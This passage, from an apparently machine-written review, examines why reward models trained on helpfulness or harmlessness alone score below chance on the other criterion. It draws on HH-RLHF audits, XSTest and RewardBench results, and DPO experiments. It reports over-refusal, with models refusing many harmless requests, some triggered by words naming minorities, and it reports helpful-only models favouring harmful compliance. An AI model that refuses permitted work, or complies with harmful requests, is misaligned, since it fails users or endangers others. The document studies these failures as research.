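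Averaging over 18 models of each kind reduces the effect of random differences in training on the Copenhagen results, but not the uncertainty from the small test sets, because all 18 rank the same 95 or 47 pairs. Pairs from the same conversation may also resemble each other. A typical Anthropic conversation gave about four comparisons. If these were so alike that they counted as one, the standard error for SteamSHP-XL would double to 2 points, and its accuracy would still be 8 standard errors below chance.

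For SteamSHP-XL, sampling error is therefore a minor problem. Without correction for noise, the correlation could be anywhere from about −0.53 to −0.42, a much narrower range than the one from the choice of $\varepsilon$. The same model also scored 38.4% on Anthropic's harmlessness data in the RewardBench study, which would imply a correlation of −0.36. A fixed model should get the same score on the same pairs presented the same way, so the four-point gap probably arose because the pairs were selected or presented differently.

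### What a paper would have to report

The original 2022 result doesn't allow even the first step, because Bai and colleagues show the cross-accuracies only as curves. A paper that wanted readers to draw conclusions about correlation would need to give:

- the cross-accuracy as a number, with the number of test pairs and of separate conversations
- how often a second person, answering the same question, reversed the labels in that test set, preferably broken down by how close the call was
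- helpfulness and harmlessness labels for the same pairs, so that readers can count how often the criteria themselves disagree and measure the model's own accuracy where its cross-accuracy was measured
- accuracy for refusal pairs and other pairs separately, with the number of each
- the score differences for each pair, to show whether they are anywhere near normal

The two labels matter most because with them one could estimate the correlation between the criteria without a reward model, so the model's mistakes would not affect the estimate. The Peking University group's public data already provide most of what that calculation needs.

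## Which explanations fit the differences between the experiments

Published cross-accuracies range from under 1% to 71%, which is too wide to be explained by one fixed amount of conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. The experiments differ in whether a model's training labels used one criterion or both, whether its training prompts included both ordinary requests and red-team prompts, and how many test pairs compare a refusal with an answer. The table groups the main cases by these differences, with accuracies in per cent.

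| Models and test | Criteria in the training labels | Both kinds of prompt in training? | Refusal pairs in the harmlessness test | Helpfulness model on harmlessness | Harmlessness model on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | One | No | At most 56% | Far below 50 | Far below 50 |
| SteamSHP-XL, Anthropic's data | One | No | At most 56% | 34.2 | – |
| SteamSHP-XL, Meta's data | One | No | About 18% | 43.8 | – |
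| Copenhagen, XSTest | One | No | 100% | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| Copenhagen, AlpacaEval Easy | One | No | – | – | 17.8 |
| Two GPT-2 models of Lee and colleagues | One | No | Unknown | 26.0* | 26.0* |
| Berkeley | One | Yes | About 100% | 47.6 | 49.5 |
| Peking University, Anthropic's data | One | Yes | At most 56% | 38.0 | 54.6 |
| Llama 2, Anthropic's data | Both | Yes | At most 56% | 71.0 | 55.4 |
| Llama 2, Meta's data | Both | Yes | About 18% | 62.8 | 56.2 |

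Asterisks mark figures that show how often the two models ranked a pair the same way, rather than how often they matched people's labels. For Berkeley and Meta, the refusal column counts pairs with one safe and one unsafe response because that is the closest published figure. The 56% comes from an audit of Anthropic's data, described below.

Every model trained on one criterion and one kind of prompt scores below 50%. The models in the last four rows were trained on both kinds of prompt, and only one of their eight accuracies, the Peking group's 38.0%, is clearly below chance.

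There are four main explanations for these differences. Helpfulness and harmlessness may favour different responses to the same request. A model trained on one kind of prompt may learn a general preference for complying or declining and apply it to prompts where it is wrong. The way Anthropic collected and labelled HH-RLHF may create part of the opposition. In Llama 2 and similar cases, including some of the other kind of data in training may hide a gap that would otherwise appear. Several of these could be true at once, and helpfulness models' scores on harmlessness comparisons needn't have the same cause as harmlessness models' scores on helpfulness comparisons.

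### Conflict on the same request

If helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on dangerous requests, a helpful-only model should score badly on harmlessness comparisons for those requests, even after training on such requests. The conflict should disappear on ordinary requests, where neither response does any harm.

The Peking group's helpful-only model fits this explanation well. It was trained on people's helpfulness rankings of responses to dangerous requests, so it didn't have to extrapolate from ordinary requests. It still scored well below chance on harmlessness.

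The Berkeley helpful-only model had also trained on red-team prompts labelled for helpfulness, but its 47.6% is consistent with guessing. The results may differ because the two groups defined "helpful" differently. The Peking annotators had to ignore harm when they ranked helpfulness. GPT-3.5 labelled the Berkeley data using instructions based on Anthropic's, and Anthropic had let refusals count as helpful. This explanation is only plausible, because the two tests also used different pairs. If it is right, how much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on dangerous requests depends a good deal on whether the definition of helpfulness leaves out harm.

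Conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is a poor explanation for the harmless-only models' low scores, which come from helpfulness tests made up mostly of ordinary requests. A full cookie recipe is no more harmful than a vague one, yet the harmless-only models of Tanwar and Atanasova usually scored the weaker answer higher. They also scored refusals above harmless answers, which scoring on harm alone would not produce. If conflict were the only cause, scores on ordinary requests would be close to the Berkeley harmless-only model's 49.5%.

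### A preference carried over to unfamiliar prompts

Another possible explanation is that a harmless-only model learns from red-team prompts that declining is better and applies this to every request, while a helpful-only model learns that answering is better and does the same. If so, each model's choices should hardly depend on the request, and training on the other kind of prompt should weaken the effect even if responses are still judged by the same criterion.

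Both predictions fit the results fairly well. On XSTest, the Copenhagen specialist models' choices were almost the same whether or not a request was dangerous. The Berkeley harmless-only model and the Peking group's cost model, both trained on ordinary requests labelled for harm, scored close to chance on helpfulness.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found a similar failure by accident in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, a study of how to make chat assistants safer. To measure harm automatically, they trained a small language model on red-team conversations that hired workers had rated from 0 (no harmful responses) to 4. The model also rated responses to ordinary instructions as harmful. In another test set, it gave high harm scores to explanations of sensible advice, such as riding a bike instead of driving to reduce pollution.

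The researchers blamed the training data, which contained only red-team questions. They trained a second version after adding 2,000 examples of helpful conversations from Open Assistant, all marked as harmless. This version gave low harm scores to the ordinary responses and still showed the same safety patterns on the other test sets.

The added examples showed the model what ordinary conversations look like and that they are harmless, but gave it no information about which of two answers is more helpful. They were still enough to stop the false alarms, which supports the idea that narrow prompts cause the problem. However, this result doesn't measure cross-accuracy, because the model rated each response on an absolute scale. It could have rated every answer to an ordinary request too high and still ranked any two of them correctly.

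Theoretical work from 2026 offers a way to measure how far training data settles a model's behaviour on a new test. Pukdee and colleagues call their measure connectivity. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}(f-g)}$$

where $f$ and $g$ are any two scoring rules that the model could learn, $\Delta f$ is the lead that $f$ gives one response over the other, and $\inf$ means the lowest value that the ratio can take. The variance is taken over responses to the same test prompt. If two rules give nearly the same leads on all the training pairs but very different scores on the test, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the training data can't show which rule is right.

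Two such rules are "prefer the response that complies" and "prefer the response that a sensible adviser would give". They rank almost every pair of soup recipes the same way, so ordinary requests barely distinguish them, but they rank responses about the neighbour's back door differently.

Pukdee and colleagues also computed connectivity for four real datasets. They took 10,000 comparisons from each and trained a linear head on the fixed representations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested every version of the head on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, using labels from another reward model.

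| Training data | Connectivity to the test (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 74.8 |
| SHP (Reddit) | 15.14 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 82.2 |

The two safety-related datasets have the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy, which the researchers attribute to mismatched subject matter. But connectivity doesn't fully predict accuracy, since PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly higher accuracy. The researchers also find that the typical size of the score differences matters.

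All four accuracies are far above 50%, so they are evidence of weaker transfer, not reversed preferences. HH-RLHF wasn't split by criterion, and a harmless-only model might do much worse. Low connectivity by itself doesn't predict which way a model will err. It means the data don't determine which rule the model learns, so some other influence must, such as which rule is easiest to learn. The helpful-only Copenhagen models almost always preferred complying, so that influence must be strong and consistent.

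A simple preference for refusals can't explain the harmless-only models' low score on AlpacaEval Easy. The Peking helpful-only model ranked refusals low even though it had seen dangerous prompts in training, so its preference for complying came from its labels, not from unfamiliar prompts.

### What the harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF reward

Random labelling mistakes only pull accuracy towards 50%, so they can't explain a model that scores below chance. That would require labels that systematically favour the wrong kind of response.

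Chehbouni and colleagues looked for such patterns by reading a random tenth of the preferred responses in the harmlessness data, about 4,200 in all. They sorted these into three groups:

| Preferred response | Share |
|---|---|
| Refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm | 11.8% |
| Fails to answer: nonsense, a repeated question, "I don't understand" | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

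The researchers sorted the conversations themselves and read each one only once, so the exact shares are uncertain. But their results broadly agree with those of Bianchi and colleagues, who decided against using HH-RLHF as safety training data because its responses to malicious questions are often generic and don't contain a reasonable refusal.

The shares also limit how many refusal pairs the data can contain. Even counting failures as refusals, the preferred response declined to answer in at most 56% of comparisons. That could be enough to explain SteamSHP-XL's score of 34.2%. On two of the benchmark sets run by Lambert and colleagues, the model ranked 3% and 20% of refusal pairs correctly. If it does about as badly on Anthropic's refusal pairs and gets half of the rest right, refusal pairs would have to make up between 34% and 53% of the test set, which is just within the limit.

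Proper refusals are too rare to explain SteamSHP-XL's low accuracy on their own. A model that chose wrongly on all the pairs with proper refusals (11.8%) and guessed on the rest would still score 44%. So unless length or some other feature is responsible, much of the low accuracy must come from pairs where the "harmless" response was a failure.

A person judging helpfulness would presumably also prefer a relevant answer to gibberish, so in a narrow sense the criteria do conflict on these pairs. A clear explanation of the danger would have been harmless too, and far more useful, but workers could only choose between the two responses they were shown. The conflict here is largely due to the limits of a 2022 language model.

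The failures could also explain why harmless-only models give low scores to good answers to ordinary requests. A model that has learned to score "I don't understand" above a fluent, detailed answer has learned more than a preference for refusals, and may well score a detailed recipe below a vague one. Some red-team prompts also give no reason for caution, such as one worker's question about what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

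Chehbouni and colleagues then tested what assistants learn from the data. They trained three older language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. After training on the helpfulness half alone, the assistants refused at most 1.4% of XSTest's dangerous requests. After training on all of HH-RLHF, they refused 44–63% of the dangerous requests, but also 16–34% of the harmless ones. (The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so an apology for not understanding could count as one.)

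Some of the needless refusals were linked to particular words. In a second test about discrimination, the GPT-2 assistant refused 92% of harmless questions that mentioned African Americans and only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Several terms for minorities, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", are more common in the red-team half of the data, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness half. When the researchers removed every comparison whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms, the GPT-2 assistant's refusals of harmless XSTest requests fell from 34% to 23%, but its refusals of dangerous requests also fell, from 61% to 49%. The Pythia assistant refused slightly more harmless requests after the filtering.

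In their audit, Chehbouni and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers have come to treat the limits of one dataset as an inevitable trade-off. They surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's 2022 paper. Half of these papers mention a trade-off or an "alignment tax" as a consequence of making models safer, rather than as a possible result of crude objectives or poor data.

This criticism seems largely fair, since Bai and colleagues attributed part of the tension to their own collection process. But the audit doesn't show that better data would remove the opposition. To test that, the auditors would have needed to train a harmless-only model on improved labels for the same prompts, which they didn't do. They also accept that the two goals can conflict in principle, as when a user asks how to kill someone.

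Revel and colleagues measured the feature weights in Open Assistant's model and found that HH-RLHF turned the weight on harmlessness positive and made the model reward refusals more, while the weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. That fall would be expected if many of the preferred responses were clumsy failures, but the model trained on both halves of the data and the analysis doesn't separate their effects.

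After training, harmlessness and helpfulness were both among the features that raised the score most, so both can raise a response's score within one model and on the same texts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are opposites. The regression estimates one average weight for each feature, though, so the two could still conflict on some requests.

Revel and colleagues also examined the 26% of pairs that the final model ranked against the label. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the model ranked as labelled both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that it ranked against the label both times. Many of the model's apparent errors are therefore probably doubtful labels. This is good evidence of label noise, but noise can't have created the true opposition and only makes that opposition harder to measure.

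### Does the opposition survive outside HH-RLHF?

Defenders of the conflict explanation can point out that the Copenhagen models also scored far below 50% on sets from RewardBench and RM-Bench, whose labels don't come from Anthropic's red-teamers. These scores do show that odd labels in Anthropic's *test* set aren't the whole cause.

The training labels remain a possible explanation. All 54 Copenhagen models were trained on HH-RLHF, and a model that has learned from it to prefer failed answers will apply that preference on any benchmark. Tanwar and Atanasova count more than 501 public reward models trained on the dataset, so agreement among public models may also be less independent than it looks.

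Models trained mostly or entirely on labels from outside HH-RLHF are a better test of whether that dataset alone causes the opposition, and three of them were trained for helpfulness. The Peking helpful-only model learned from that group's own labels. Open Assistant's earlier model had no training on HH-RLHF and still gave harmlessness a negative weight. SteamSHP-XL did train on some of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, but nearly nine tenths of its examples came from Reddit. All three tend to score the more harmful response higher on red-team material, so HH-RLHF can't be the only source of the opposition in helpfulness-trained models.

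The Peking group's cost model is the only comparable harmlessness model trained on other labels. The next table uses the results of Lambert and colleagues to compare it with the average for the harmless-only Copenhagen models.

| Test | Correct response | Copenhagen, trained on HH-RLHF | Peking cost model |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest should-refuse | Refusal | 98.7 | 99.4 |
| XSTest should-respond | Answer | 5.8 | 35.2 |
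| AlpacaEval Easy | Better answer | 17.8 | 43.0 |
| AlpacaEval Length | Better answer | 37.5 | 67.4 |
| AlpacaEval Hard | Better answer | 15.8 | 74.7 |

Both kinds of model almost always score refusals of dangerous requests above compliance, and both score refusals too highly when a request only sounds dangerous. But the cost model doesn't strongly favor worse answers over good ones, as the other kind does. It scores the better answer higher in 43.0% of the 100 pairs in AlpacaEval Easy, which is within the range expected by chance, and in well over 50% of pairs in the other two AlpacaEval sets.

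This suggests that excessive refusal is a common result of training on harm labels, while the preference for worse answers to ordinary requests may be specific to HH-RLHF. However, the cost model was trained on some ordinary requests as well as dangerous ones, and at 7 billion parameters, it is several times the size of the largest Copenhagen model. Either difference could have produced the better scores. Training a harmless-only model on just the dangerous prompts in the Peking data would separate the effect of the labels from that of the prompts, and would take fairly little compute.

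### Training data of the other kind

Llama 2's two reward models, the main apparent counterexample to Anthropic's result, were both trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. That may be why they scored above chance on both kinds of comparison. If so, a fairly small amount of data of the other kind should be enough to raise a model's accuracy on that kind of comparison, and models that differ only in having such data should differ sharply in that accuracy.

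There is good evidence that adding comparisons of the missing kind changes how a reward model scores them. Anthropic's large models improved steeply with the first few thousand such comparisons, and Open Assistant's model began to reward harmlessness only after training on HH-RLHF. We can therefore infer little from Llama 2's 71.0% on Anthropic's harmlessness data about what a version trained only on helpfulness comparisons would have scored.

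Mixed training data don't always help a model with the other kind of comparison. Anthropic's harmless-only models scored far below chance on helpfulness comparisons despite earlier training on StackExchange and Reddit preferences. Its helpful-only models scored far below chance on harmlessness comparisons, although refusals had probably won some of their training comparisons. To help, the data seem to need enough examples of how to treat the missing kind of prompt, at the right stage of training.

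It also matters whether the new data bring new labels or only new prompts. For the harmless-only models, new prompts alone may remove most of the problem. The Berkeley model had no helpfulness labels, yet it came within six points of Meta's Safety model, which had some. For the helpful-only models, labels seem to matter more. The Berkeley and Peking models trained on dangerous prompts labelled for helpfulness scored below 50% on harmlessness, while Meta's Helpfulness model, which had harmlessness labels in its training mixture, scored far higher. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. But it fits the earlier evidence that a harmless-only model errs mostly on comparisons that don't involve harm, while a helpful-only model lacks information about harm.

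The data mixture may have narrowed the gap rather than hidden it. Meta's Helpfulness model did well on both criteria, which would be impossible if people had ranked the same pairs in opposite orders on the two criteria. The model probably learned from the added data when each standard applies.

### From reward models to assistants

Reward model accuracy measures how well a model ranks fixed pairs of responses. It isn't enough to predict how a trained assistant will behave, because the assistant writes new responses and its behaviour also depends on its starting point and the order of its training.

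In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used DPO, without a reward model, to train four open language models as agents that carry out tasks with simulated tools. Safety here means avoiding harmful actions, and refusing is seldom the right response. For example, one task is to free up disk space without deleting important files. Agents trained first for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of the safety advantage that safety training alone gave over helpfulness training alone. In the reverse order, almost none of the gain in helpfulness survived. Plaut notes that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective, which would also explain why safety lasted.

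Another result from the same study bears more directly on conflict. Safety and helpfulness scores were almost unrelated in the training data ($R^2$ = 0.01), but changes in the two were strongly opposed across the trained agents ($R^2$ = 0.77). The data included behaviour that was both safe and helpful, such as gathering information before acting. Even agents trained on both goals together ended up on the same trade-off line, though the dataset for that combined training was much smaller. Plaut leaves the cause open, but the result shows that models can have a strong trade-off after training even when the examples they learned from have almost none.
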